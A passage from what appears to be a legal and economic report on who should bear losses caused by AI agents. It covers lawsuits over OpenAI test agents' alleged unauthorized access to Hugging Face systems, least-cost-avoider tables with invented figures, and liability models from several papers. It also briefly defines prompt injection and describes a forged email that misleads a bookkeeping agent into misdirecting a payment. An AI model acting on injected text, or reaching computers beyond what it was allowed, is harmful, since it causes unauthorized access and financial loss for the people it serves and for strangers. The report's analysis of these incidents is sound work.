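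An earlier suit has a similar limit. On September 29 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI under the same law, arguing that the incident had diverted the group's work and resources. LASST wants an order against further unauthorized access and accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

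LASST also alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-access statute, which applies to people who knowingly access a computer. The group alleges that the agents knowingly accessed computers, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or willful blindness. If a court required proof of what a human knew, a victim with a strong case that the testing was careless could still lose under this statute.

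The two suits may therefore change how OpenAI runs its tests without establishing what a stranger can recover. They also don't address recourse, because OpenAI both built the models and ran the tests, so no separate deployer or user could share the cost.

### How strict the victim's claim should be

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) divides cases by whether the injured person chose to rely on the agent. Its term "deployer" includes people this report would call users, such as a client who uses an AI tool instead of a lawyer. This client can limit the harm by checking the tool's work or not using it. If the client were fully informed about the tool, competition would reward better developers, and the law would mainly need to make developers disclose what they know.

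Because agents are unpredictable, developers cannot provide all that information. Herbosch therefore favors making developers liable for poor performance too, especially when the system is complex, but reducing their liability if the person relying on it was careless. A client who was clearly warned that the tool invents legal citations but filed its work unread would recover less than one who was not warned.

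External liability concerns people who made no such choice. Herbosch's examples include a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car and a patient who does not know that a doctor is using AI to read scans. Leaving the loss with them would not make anyone more careful, since people cannot take precautions against a system they do not know about. Herbosch would give victims a claim against both the developer and the deployer. The developer would be strictly liable, while the deployer's liability would depend on its conduct, with a duty of care that rises as it learns more about the agent's limits.

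Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for suing companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current agents. One reason is that the same model can write software, advise a patient or run a customer-service desk, and a standard of reasonable care can adjust to each use. Product liability has gaps for these models, including when a company uses a model internally, as OpenAI did in its tests.

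The other reason is that AI can benefit people who do not pay for it. Suppose that for each customer, a system earns its developer $2, gives outsiders $4 of unpaid benefits and causes other outsiders $3 of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains a net $3. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 per customer and withdraw the system. Under negligence, it would owe no damages because it had taken reasonable care, so it would keep selling and the injured outsiders would bear the $3.

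Herbosch recognizes the same problem but is reluctant to solve it at the victims' expense. Public subsidies or compulsory insurance could cover part of the cost while victims kept their claims. That would be fairer to victims, but someone would have to estimate the benefits to third parties and raise the money. The argument for lighter liability is weaker for some agents than others. A drug research agent may help millions of people who never pay its developer, whereas a bookkeeping agent mostly benefits the firm that subscribes to it.

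Ramakrishnan defends negligence but proposes two reforms that would matter a great deal to strangers. First, courts would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Second, they would adopt a "malfunction doctrine", which would let a victim take such a case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The doctrine would also apply when a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. A company in Hugging Face's position could then rely on the nature of the attack to get its case before a jury.

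With those reforms, the two proposals would differ less in practice than their labels suggest, but they would still lead to different outcomes when a developer proves that it took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that government regulation is needed alongside tort law.

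### People with a contract somewhere in the chain

Herbosch's distinction depends on whether a person chose the AI, which usually matches the line between strangers and contracting parties. A patient, however, has a relationship with the doctor, and often a contract, but may not have chosen the AI. The same mismatch arises for customers, employees and merchants.

#### A deployer's customer

Jake Moffatt had a contract with Air Canada and used its chatbot voluntarily. A default rule could divide ordinary financial losses between a business and a customer like Moffatt, subject to mandatory consumer protections. The case for such a rule is weaker if the customer does not know that the business is using an agent, and so cannot decide whether to trust it.

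The customer usually has no contract with the developer, but the business's terms might also limit the developer's liability. Courts already enforce comparable terms in shipping. In *Norfolk Southern Railway v. Kirby* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court let a railroad rely on liability limits in shipping contracts it had not signed, after a derailment damaged machinery it was carrying. The machinery's owner had at least hired a company to arrange the shipment. A business customer that accepts a clear limit covering the developer is in a similar position, whereas a stranger has not agreed to any terms.

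#### An employee

An employee has a contract with the user, who is their employer, but generally does not choose the employer's software and may risk dismissal by refusing to work with it. So an employee's claim should not shrink because the employer accepted a cap on the deployer's liability. If the joinery firm's agent sends a carpenter's wages to the wrong account, the firm still owes the wages and can seek recourse from the deployer under their contract.

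American workers' compensation law already separates the victim's claim from recourse in this way. If an agent restarted a saw during maintenance and injured the carpenter, the employer's insurance would pay benefits without proof of fault. The carpenter generally could not sue the employer, but could sue a software company whose carelessness contributed to the injury. In most states, that company could not make the employer share the damages unless the employer had expressly agreed to indemnify it. The two companies can change this default by contract without affecting the carpenter's claim.

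#### A merchant dealing with someone else's agent

When the joinery firm's agent orders timber, the merchant has a contract with the firm but none with the deployer or developer. A default rule between the merchant and the firm suits losses from the sale itself, such as a late payment. The merchant can ask for a deposit, set a cancellation fee or refuse the order. If the merchant sells through a marketplace, the marketplace's terms can also bind both sides.

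Other losses have little to do with the sale. If the agent corrupted the merchant's stock records while checking a delivery date, the merchant would be much like a stranger to the deployer. The sales contract might give the merchant a claim against the joinery firm, but a liability cap agreed between the firm and the deployer should not limit the merchant's claim against the deployer.

The answer may change if the merchant knowingly admits agents. Billtrust checks BILL's agent before admitting it, so it can set liability terms first. A merchant can't do that when an agent visits its website looking like an ordinary shopper. A deployer that wants to rely on a merchant's consent should therefore have to show that its agent identified itself and that the merchant could have turned it away.

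## Identifying who can prevent the loss most cheaply

When the contracts between companies and their customers don't cover a loss, economists usually recommend putting it on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. The joinery firm's case has four candidates. The AI laboratory could test its model against forged emails, the accounting-software company could limit what the agent may pay, the bank could check the receiving account, and the firm could read every invoice.

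### Calabresi's test

The idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) helped found the economic analysis of law. Posner (2005) recounts in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that Calabresi took the main purpose of accident law to be minimizing the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them, which means that, as under the Learned Hand test, some accidents are not worth preventing.

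Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) connect the test to Coase's argument. Because the parties usually can't bargain beforehand, a court should place the loss directly on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, whether that is the injurer, the victim or someone else.

The test is simplest when one party's precaution is enough. In an example from Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, two bystanders stand on opposite sides of a river in which a person is drowning. One rescuer is enough, and a second would be wasted effort. Precautions against an agent's mistakes are less tidy. A spending limit makes testing the model less valuable but does not make it worthless, so a rule-maker has to compare combinations:

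1. List what each party could do to prevent the loss.
2. Estimate what each precaution costs and what share of the risk it removes.
3. For every combination, add the cost of the precautions to the loss that would remain.
4. Find the combination with the lowest total.

If *L* is the expected loss without precautions, and each precaution costs *c* and removes a share *r* of the risk, the total for a combination is:

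(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …) + *L* × (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × …

### The bookkeeping agent

The figures in this example are invented. Without precautions, the bookkeeping agent causes an expected loss of $1,000 per customer per year, equivalent to one misdirected $20,000 payment every 20 years. Testing by the developer costs $60 per customer and halves the risk. Spending limits set by the deployer cost $40 and cut the risk by 60%. A check by the bank costs $100 and cuts it by 30%. If the user reviews every payment, the staff time costs $900 and the risk falls by 80%.

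| Precautions | Cost | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| User review | $900 | $200 | $1,100 |
| Bank check | $100 | $700 | $800 |
| Developer testing | $60 | $500 | $560 |
| Deployer limits | $40 | $400 | $440 |
| Deployer limits and bank check | $140 | $280 | $420 |
| Developer testing and deployer limits | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Developer testing, deployer limits and bank check | $200 | $140 | $340 |
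| All four | $1,100 | $28 | $1,128 |

If only one party takes precautions, the deployer can do so at the lowest total cost, $440. User review reduces the risk most, but it costs more than it saves. The cheapest combination is developer testing with deployer limits, at a total cost of $300. Adding the bank check would reduce expected losses by another $60 but cost $100.

If the developer did no testing, the bank check would be worth buying, because the deployer's limits alone would leave a loss of $400 and the check would remove $120 of it. Whether a party can prevent the loss cheaply therefore depends on what the others already do. It also depends on the size of the customer. With the same costs and percentages, the bank check becomes worthwhile once the expected loss passes about $1,670 a year, and full user review at about $8,000.

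The result also depends on which precautions are considered. Suppose the joinery firm reviewed only payments to new or changed accounts, and this cost $30 a year and removed 40% of the remaining risk. Adding this review to testing and spending limits would reduce the total from $300 to $250. The firm may therefore be able to check the few riskiest payments cheaply, even though reviewing every payment is expensive.

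Rough estimates may be good enough. Among the original four precautions, testing and spending limits remain the cheapest combination as long as testing costs less than $180 per customer or, at $60, removes more than 20% of the risk. The result is more sensitive to the assumption that risk reductions multiply. If testing caught only errors that the limits would have stopped, the two together would cost $500, more than the limits alone.

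Posner, a federal judge and scholar of law and economics, criticized Calabresi for reasoning about such effects without data. Calabresi had said that replacing fault-based claims with workers' compensation made an "enormous" difference to the number of workplace accidents. Posner replied that the effect was unclear, and that injuries may even have increased because workers became less careful. A joinery firm that knows the deployer will pay might similarly stop reading its bank statements. A rule-maker should therefore want measured error rates, ideally from comparing customers with and without a precaution.

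Even the cheapest combination leaves $200 of expected loss, which someone must bear even though everyone took sensible care. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) divide Calabresi's idea into several factors, including who can most cheaply reduce the risk, who can most cheaply do less of the risky activity, and who can best bear the risk that remains. For the bookkeeping agent, these could be three different parties. The deployer sets the limits, the user decides how many payments to delegate, and the bank may have the most money. When the factors point to different parties, sharing the remaining loss can work better than putting it all on one of them.

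### Developer, professional user or deepest pocket

Herbosch argues that the producer of an AI agent is generally the least-cost avoider, because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and the system's opacity makes faults hard for anyone else to find or fix. In the bookkeeping example, though, developer testing alone costs $120 more in total than deployer limits alone. Part of the disagreement is about who counts as the producer. Herbosch means whoever develops the AI agent or system, which includes the accounting-software company as well as the laboratory that trained its model. Under that definition, the argument fits the cheapest pair in the table.

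Herbosch also points out that producers can spread the cost of safety measures through their prices. This suggests they can afford precautions, but it doesn't make the precautions cheaper. Herbosch would still hold users responsible for risks they understood, but the owner of a joinery firm who has read only that "AI can make mistakes" understands little about the risk.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about securities law. It criticizes the FAIRR Act, a Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to violate securities laws, unless the providers take reasonable preventive steps. A brokerage already has a compliance team and knows what it is trading. In Cato's view, even an amateur investor can get legal advice about one known transaction for less than it would cost the provider to guard against every possible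 violation.

Cato's argument compares the cost to one user with the provider's total cost for all users. Suppose advice costs an investor $500 and a compliance program costs the provider $2 million. Spread over 50,000 users, the program costs $40 each, and it could be the better precaution even if it missed some violations. Cato's argument is stronger when the user has information that the provider could not get at a reasonable cost, such as whether a trader has inside knowledge of a merger. The joinery firm knows which invoices it disputes, but not how often the model treats a forged email as genuine.

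#### Who responds to liability

Making a party liable for a loss may not lead it to prevent that loss, even if it could do so cheaply. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, therefore looks for the cheapest "deterrable" cost avoider. The thief who forged the timber merchant's email could have prevented the loss at no cost, but liability cannot deter a thief whom nobody can find.

Logue considers consumers hard to deter from risking physical injury because they misjudge the danger and their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using risky AI products. Under Logue's proposed federal scheme, modeled on workers' compensation, manufacturers and deployers would therefore pay for all physical injuries from AI systems, regardless of fault. Companies would also need to be able to insure the remaining risk at a reasonable price. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and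 Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for such liability overlooks how much it would raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance. If this is right, compensating victims through a company's liability could be expensive even when that company can prevent the injury most cheaply.

Logue treats financial losses differently because a falling market hurts many customers at once and no AI adviser can control it. Logue would not make advisers guarantee investment results, but would hold them strictly liable for failures of execution. A payment to a thief's account looks more like an execution failure than a bad investment. The accounting-software company could reply that its agent carried out the instruction it had and that a criminal deceived the agent.

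The joinery firm is also easier to deter than Logue's consumers because it stands to lose $20,000 of its own money. But an owner who has approved 300 correct payments may approve the next one without reading it. Reviewing every payment would then still take time but remove much less than 80% of the risk.

#### Ability to prevent and resources to pay

Kolt proposes allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence includes whether a party has access to safety-test results and whether it can change the agent's design or operation.

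The criterion is a party's ability to prevent the loss, whether or not it has used that ability. Agency law often makes a principal's liability depend on how much control it exercises, and Kolt warns that applying this rule to AI would reward companies for supervising their agents less. An accounting-software company that set no spending limits could argue that it should pay less than a rival that set them, because it exercised less control over its agent. Under Kolt's approach, the company would be liable because it could have set limits.

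Kolt's two criteria can point to different parties. If a five-person start-up runs the bookkeeping agent, it can set spending limits for $40 per customer but may be unable to pay a $20,000 claim. The bank can pay the claim, but its check on transactions prevents too little loss for what it costs. If the bank is liable because it has money, nobody could have a reason to set the limits, unless the bank can make the start-up set them. Cato similarly objects to suing AI providers, which would attract claims because they can pay and would end up paying in place of the people who broke the law. It is better to assign liability based on ability to prevent the loss and deal with ability to pay separately, for instance through insurance.

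Kolt also sees a risk in holding specialized agents to a higher standard of care than general ones. Such a standard for bookkeeping agents, for example, could discourage OpenAI or Google from building them, even though it seems reasonable. Smaller companies with fewer resources might then supply less reliable agents.

### What platforms owe

Only a platform, such as a bank or marketplace, can refuse all AI agents as a precaution. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) examine when it should be free to do so. They propose "certified delegation", under which a platform could not reject an agent merely for being automated if the user had authorized it and it met a verifiable standard for security, record-keeping and accountability. The platform could still exclude agents that failed the standard. The proposal divides responsibility as follows, with "agent provider" corresponding most closely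 to the deployer.

| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the user's authorization, unsafe automation, privacy breaches, missing logs and misleading claims about compliance |
| Platform | Arbitrary refusal of certified agents, refusal that favors its own products, failure to record reasons for a refusal, and careless login or interface security |
| Account holder (the user) | Deliberately authorizing a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, using the agent unlawfully, or knowingly overriding required warnings |
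| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, and failure to update standards after learning of a risk |

The platform's duty to admit agents makes economic sense because a ban costs the platform little and its customers a lot. Suppose the bookkeeping agent saves the joinery firm $1,500 of work a year. Developer testing, deployer limits and the remaining losses cost $300, so the agent's net benefit is $1,200. A bank that banned the agent would prevent every misdirected payment but eliminate that net benefit. The cost of a precaution has to include the benefits other people lose because of it.

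Under this division, the joinery firm's bank would be liable if its careless login system let an impostor operate the account. It would apparently not be liable for omitting an extra check on a payment that the firm's own agent made with valid credentials. This matches the table, where the bank's $100 check is not worth its cost once the developer and deployer have acted.

Zhang and Xu put liability on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk, but they acknowledge that their model does not produce a unique liability rule. Their simulations don't identify one either. In one simulation of a hypothetical shopping market worth $50 billion a year, certification's benefits included $3.73 billion from extra investment in agents and only $0.05 billion from direct risk reduction. The simulation is therefore mostly about access to platforms and is weak evidence about who should cover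 the loss from a misdirected payment.

### When the party who can act cannot judge

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that AI undermines Calabresi's test. In traditional accidents, the party best placed to prevent harm could often also judge whether a precaution was worth its cost, but AI separates these abilities. A physician, driver or loan officer may look like the cheapest avoider because they were the last person who could have stopped the harm, even though they have no real control over the risks built into the system.

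Segal would instead hold the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor" liable, meaning the party best able to observe, evaluate and manage risk across a whole population of users. Control over the training data, the model's architecture and the monitoring systems would help to identify that party. The joinery firm could have stopped the payment by telephoning the timber merchant, but it has seen only one forged email and cannot tell whether calling about every change of details is worthwhile. A company that sees thousands of such emails can make that judgment.

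The best reply is that the test can already account for this. In a 1972 article that Segal builds on, Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed holding liable the party best able both to weigh accident costs against avoidance costs and to act on the result. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa note that legal scholars have since distinguished the party best suited to make this judgment from the party best suited to act on it. If a loan officer would have to audit a credit model to discover its errors, the cost of the audit is part of the cost of avoiding the loss, so the loan officer can no longer avoid it cheaply. Segal's objection is a good one against courts that look only at the last human involved, but it has less force against a comparison that includes every party and the cost of information.

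Sometimes the party who knows about a risk can also inform the party who can act on it. If the laboratory knows that its model accepts one forged invoice in 50, it could tell the accounting-software company, which could then require a second check. Disclosure should count among the developer's precautions and may be the cheapest of them. Conversely, a company with data on millions of users may not know that this merchant has used the same bank for 30 years.

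Ordinary liability rules can still work when judging and acting are divided. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) model decisions in which an algorithm makes a prediction and a human operator exercises judgment, and find that a negligence rule generally produces the best outcome where courts can use it.

### How the answer changes with the failure

The $1,000 expected loss combines failures with different causes. A model error is a mistake the agent makes despite having good information and suitable limits, such as reading $2,000 as $20,000. Excessive permissions let an agent do things its job doesn't require, such as changing a supplier's bank details when it only needs to pay invoices. Bad instructions come from the user, who might say "pay everything outstanding" and forget that two invoices are in dispute. Manipulation occurs when outside content misleads the agent, as the forged email did. A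 well-known form is prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains text that the model treats as a command.

The next table uses invented percentages for the share of each type of loss that a precaution would prevent. Each row assumes that the whole $1,000 comes from one type of failure. The developer's, deployer's and bank's precautions cost the same as before, but the user's precaution is now writing clear instructions, which costs $50 a year.

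| Failure | Developer testing | Deployer limits | Bank check | Clear instructions | Cheapest combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 90% | 20% | 10% | 0% | Developer alone, $160 |
| Excessive permissions | 10% | 90% | 30% | 0% | Deployer alone, $140 |
| Bad instructions | 10% | 10% | 0% | 80% | User alone, $250 |
| Manipulation | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0% | Developer, deployer and bank, $280 |

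Each party is the least-cost avoider for some type of failure. The bank was not worth including in the earlier example, but it is worth including when the failure is manipulation, because comparing the payee's name with the name on the account can expose a thief who deceived the agent.

Permissions can also be the user's responsibility. Zhang and Xu want users to authorize tasks separately, so that permission to compare products does not include permission to buy them. They also want agents to ask for confirmation before making irreversible transfers or changing security settings. If the deployer offers these controls with cautious defaults and the user turns them off after a clear warning, the user can probably prevent the loss more cheaply than the deployer. But the deployer can prevent it more cheaply if the agent won't work without full access to the user's bank account.

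Careless instructions are harder to place in Zhang and Xu's division of duties. The user is responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding warnings, while the provider is responsible for actions outside the user's authorization. An honest but vague instruction to "pay everything outstanding" fits neither category. Herbosch would consider whether the user could have understood the risk. The owner knew about the disputed invoices, so listing them as exceptions would have taken little effort. But if the agent could tell from the firm's emails that they were disputed, having it ask first might have taken even less.

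Many losses have several causes. A forged email manipulated the joinery firm's agent, but the agent could also change bank details without confirmation, which suggests its permissions were too broad, and a better model might have detected that the email was suspicious. If the type of failure determined who bore the loss, the parties could dispute the type in nearly every case.

A single rule for all failures avoids that argument but is less accurate. If the four types each account for $250 of the expected loss, the deployer is the best single avoider at $590, followed by the developer at $660. The cheapest combination is developer testing, deployer limits and clear user instructions, at $283. If the other three types are equally common, the developer ranks ahead of the deployer once model errors exceed 32% of the expected loss, so the ranking could change with reliable data on why agents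 fail.

Whatever the liability rule, the parties need to know in advance how it applies to them. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that parties who cannot tell which of them is the least-cost avoider take too little care, partly because each one's precautions also protect the others from liability. The deployer will not always be the least-cost avoider of a misdirected payment, but if it is always liable, it will know before the payment leaves the account that it is responsible for preventing the loss.

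## Testing what a rule does to spending on safety

Developer testing and deployer spending limits are the cheapest pair of precautions for the bookkeeping agent, but under a liability rule each company decides whether to take its own precaution. It compares the cost of the precaution with the damages it would avoid, so a company that would owe no damages anyway saves nothing by taking it. A rule-maker should therefore work out what each party would do under a rule before choosing it.

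### Four rules for the bookkeeping agent

The comparison uses the same invented figures as before, with an expected loss of $1,000 per customer per year, but leaves out the bank. It also assumes that the parties cannot contract for precautions, because none of them can see whether another has taken one. Each sum in the table is the cost of a precaution plus the remaining loss.

| Who is liable | Developer | Deployer | User | Total cost |
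|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Does not test, because $60 would save it nothing | Sets limits: $40 + $400 = $440, instead of $1,000 | Does not review | $440 |
| Developer | Tests: $60 + $500 = $560, instead of $1,000 | Sets no limits, because $40 would save it nothing | Does not review | $560 |
| User | Does not test | Sets no limits | Does not review: $900 + $200 = $1,100, instead of $1,000 | $1,000 |
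| Developer, unless the deployer was careless | Tests: $60 + $200 = $260, instead of $400 | Sets limits: $40, instead of $500 | Does not review | $300 |

If the user is liable, nobody takes precautions. Full review costs the user more than it saves, and the two companies that could prevent the loss cheaply have no reason to. If the user could spend $30 to review only payments to new or changed accounts, they would, and the total would fall to $630, still the highest of the four.

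Under the last rule, a deployer that sets no spending limits counts as careless and must pay for the loss. Once the developer has tested its model, that loss averages $500, so the deployer spends $40 on limits to avoid paying it. The developer then bears the remaining loss, which gives it a reason to test.

If courts never blame a careful deployer, setting limits is worthwhile for deployers as long as courts identify more than 8% of the careless ones, since 8% of $500 is $40. If courts cannot judge a deployer's limits at all, deployers will not set them, and the total will rise to $560, the same as under ordinary developer liability.

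The reverse rule, under which the deployer is strictly liable unless the developer was careless, also leads to a total of $300. The choice between the two rules depends partly on whose care a court can assess more easily. An agent's permissions and payment caps are usually recorded, whereas a dispute about whether a laboratory tested its model adequately would need expert witnesses. That favors the rule under which the court examines the deployer's conduct.

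If the parties could see and pay for one another's precautions, all four rules would lead to the $300 combination, as Coase's argument implies. The differences in the table come entirely from the assumption that they can't.

### A model with hidden accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of this problem for AI. It models an AI developer and an "operator", an expert such as a doctor or architect who uses the AI to make decisions. In the joinery case, the operator could be the firm or the accounting-software company, depending on which supervises the agent.

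The operator chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing and harms nobody, and a risky action worth *V*. With probability *q*, the circumstances are bad and the risky action causes someone else harm *H*, which is greater than *V*. The operator then also loses *d* from damage to its reputation. For a bookkeeping agent, the risky action might be paying an invoice today and the safe one holding it back.

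Events happen in this order:

1. Chance determines whether the circumstances are good or bad, and neither player sees the result.
2. The developer decides how much to spend on raising the AI's accuracy from a baseline *p*₀ to *p*, and sets a price. Both players know *p*₀, but only the developer knows *p*.
3. The operator sees the price, forms an expectation about accuracy and decides whether to buy.
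4. The AI recommends an action. With probability *p* it is reliable and the recommendation is correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and the recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The recommendation is therefore correct with probability (1 + *p*)/2.
5. The operator can supervise the AI at a cost of *k*. Supervision exposes a hallucination with probability *m* and never raises a false alarm about a reliable answer.
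6. The operator acts, and the harm either happens or does not.

#### Why operator liability leaves accuracy at the baseline

An operator liable for the harm receives all the benefit of the risky action and pays all its costs. Its interest therefore matches society's, and it supervises the AI exactly when supervision is worth *k*.

The developer has no such incentive. The price it can charge depends on the accuracy the operator expects, and the operator can't see whether the developer has spent anything on improving accuracy. A developer that invests gets the same price as one that doesn't, and neither pays damages. The developer therefore leaves accuracy at *p*₀. The operator foresees this and pays only for that baseline.

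All of this depends on the accuracy being hidden from operators. If they could see it, the developer could charge for each improvement, and operator liability would produce the right investment as well as the right supervision.

#### How much a liable developer invests

Under developer liability, the developer pays if the operator follows a favorable recommendation and harm results. This happens only when the circumstances are bad, the AI is hallucinating, and the coin toss comes out favorable. The expected damages are therefore *q*(1 − *p*)*H*/2.

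Raising *p* reduces those damages at a constant rate of *qH*/2, so the developer keeps investing until the marginal cost of accuracy reaches that amount. If the operator supervises, it catches a share *m* of the hallucinations, and the developer saves less by preventing them:

- Without supervision: marginal cost = *qH*/2
- With supervision: marginal cost = (1 − *m*)*qH*/2

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *H* is 100 and *m* is 0.8. Without supervision, the developer invests until the marginal cost of accuracy reaches 25, or 0.25 per percentage point. With supervision, it stops at 5, or 0.05 per percentage point. Both amounts are somewhat lower than is best for society, because the developer ignores the direct benefit of better recommendations to the operator.

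Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In an invented example, the marginal cost of accuracy is 100 times the improvement over a baseline of 0.6. The developer raises accuracy to 0.85 without supervision but only to 0.65 with it. Expected harm per decision is still lower with supervision, at 1.75 rather than 3.75, because the operator catches most of the extra errors. Whether supervision is worthwhile then depends on what it costs.

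#### How developer liability changes the operator's behavior

An operator that can leave the developer to pay the damages has less reason to check the AI. If the operator also cares little about its reputation, it never checks the AI and always follows a favorable recommendation.

In Proposition 1 of the paper, operators with more reputation to lose may also supervise too little and take too many risks, but De Chiara and colleagues identify two less obvious errors, one of which is supervising too much. When the AI is quite inaccurate, it may be best to choose the safe action without spending anything on checks. But an operator that won't owe damages is more tempted by the risky action, so it pays for a check to protect its reputation.

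An operator that isn't liable may also be too cautious. It may realize that it won't bother to check the AI's recommendation once it has it. If a bad outcome would seriously damage its reputation, it may then prefer not to use the AI at all. If the same operator were liable, it would use the AI and supervise it.

#### Which rule does better

Proposition 2 compares the combined profits of the developer and operator. Because one of them fully compensates the victim, these profits also measure the benefit to society. Operator liability can do better than developer liability only if supervision is worthwhile and baseline accuracy is neither very low nor very high. Above some level of baseline accuracy, developer liability is always better.

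The paper illustrates this with *V* = 4, *d* = 4, *H* = 20, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2. With those values and its cost curve, its formulas give the following combined profits.

| Baseline accuracy, *p*₀ | Chance that the baseline AI is right | Operator liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.20 | 0 (the developer does not sell the AI) |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 2.04 | 2.19 |

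The ranking of the rules reverses at a baseline of about 0.65, where the AI's recommendation is right about 83% of the time. The values are hypothetical, so the exact figure doesn't apply to real agents, but the reversal shows that the better rule can change as AI improves. A legislature that made operators liable because early agents needed close supervision might later have to move liability to developers.

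#### How better technology can make matters worse

Proposition 3 describes three improvements that can backfire under developer liability. One is higher baseline accuracy, which can reduce combined profits because the operator may decide that the AI is good enough to use without supervision. In the earlier example, supervision at an accuracy of 0.65 kept the expected harm to 1.75. If accuracy rose to 0.70 and the operator stopped checking, the expected harm would rise to 7.5. Without supervision, accuracy would have to reach 0.93 to bring it back down to 1.75. The developer would invest more once nobody was catching the AI's errors, but this could cost more than the operator saved by not supervising.

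When operators get better at detecting hallucinations, the AI's accuracy can also fall inefficiently, because the developer expects them to catch more errors and spends less on preventing them. Greater concern for reputation can have the same effect. An operator worried about its reputation may refuse to follow the AI unless it is more accurate than the developer has any incentive to make it, in which case the developer invests nothing.

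#### Making the developer liable only if the operator checked

The paper also considers "conditional" developer liability, under which an operator pays for the harm if it did not supervise the AI but can pass the damages on to the developer if it did. This gives the operator a strong reason to supervise and still gives the developer a reason to invest in safety.

Under Proposition 4, once courts can verify that supervision took place, operator liability can be the best of the three rules only if four conditions hold together:

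- Supervision is socially worthwhile.
- Baseline accuracy is in the middle range.
- The operator has little reputation to lose.
- Courts cannot verify what the supervision found.

The last condition matters because an operator could discover a hallucination, go ahead anyway and blame the developer. The operator would be less likely to do that if it had a reputation to protect or if a court could see the result of the check.

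Conditional liability leads to more supervision than is worthwhile, some of it only to shift liability. For low-risk decisions, this wasteful checking is most likely when *m* is low, which is when checking catches the fewest errors. A user who clicks "approve" on 300 payments without reading them would still have a record of supervising every one. And if the AI is accurate enough that checking isn't worthwhile even to escape liability, the operator doesn't check and remains liable, so the developer has no reason to improve the AI further.

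The fourth rule in the bookkeeping table has a similar structure but avoids that last problem, because it makes the deployer liable only for carelessness. Under the Learned Hand test, a deployer that reasonably left an accurate agent unsupervised would not be liable, and the developer would still have a reason to invest. But the court would need to know the agent's accuracy and the cost of checking it, which is much more to prove than whether somebody checked.

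De Chiara and colleagues also consider splitting the damages in fixed shares. A larger share for the operator improves supervision but reduces the developer's investment. In the bookkeeping example, if the developer bears anywhere between 30% and about 87% of the loss, it tests its model and the deployer sets limits, so the total is $300. The split can vary this much because each precaution in the example is all-or-nothing. A developer that could choose between many levels of testing would do a little less with every reduction in its share.

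### Where delegated agents differ

The operator in the model receives a recommendation and then decides what to do. That fits a Dot that prepares a purchase for its owner to approve, but a delegated agent acts before anyone sees its recommendation. The joinery firm can restrict the agent's permissions beforehand or read its bank statement afterwards. Neither step works quite like checking a pending decision, but a liable party still has a reason to do both.

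Supervision in the model also reveals only whether the AI's answer has a sound basis, whereas the joinery firm can telephone the timber merchant and learn whether the bank account is genuine. Under Proposition 5, developer liability is always better than operator liability for low-risk decisions, those in which the risky action would be worth taking even without the AI's advice. Paying invoices probably belongs in this group, since nearly all of them are genuine. But supervision has no value for low-risk decisions in the model, because discovering that a favorable recommendation was a hallucination wouldn't change them. A telephone call that exposed a thief would change the firm's decision, so the proposition is weak support for making developers liable for misdirected payments.

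The assumption that accuracy is hidden fits large deployers less well than small firms. Without precautions, the joinery firm should expect one misdirected payment every 20 years, so its own experience will tell it almost nothing about the agent's accuracy. A deployer with 50,000 such customers would see about 2,500 a year. If a developer's new model halved that number, the deployer would notice within weeks and could pay more for the model. Accuracy is therefore more visible than hidden between a large deployer and a developer, and making the deployer liable may also lead the developer to invest in it. A start-up deployer with 40 customers would see only about two misdirected payments a year and would know little more than the joinery firm.

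The model has no repeat purchases, so the operator can't learn in this way. It also excludes contracts in which payments between the developer and operator depend on whether harm occurs. De Chiara and colleagues doubt that such contracts are practical, partly because product liability law often stops companies from limiting their liability. However, those prohibitions usually don't prevent companies from seeking recourse against each other.

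### When companies can bargain over safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a different model, in which companies can see and negotiate over safety. One provider, which corresponds to a developer, supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which correspond to its deployers. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access to the AI model and decides how much training to add, and the firms compete for customers.

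In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still invests in safety because a safer model saves the firms money, and the provider can charge them for part of that saving. It may invest too little, since it receives only part of the benefit.

In an extension that assumes firms pay for each unit of text the model processes, the provider is also liable. If the law only shifts some of the firms' existing damages to the provider, safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same. The provider raises its access fee to cover its share. For example, if the law moved $100 of a firm's expected damages to the provider, the firm would pay $100 less in damages and $100 more for the model.

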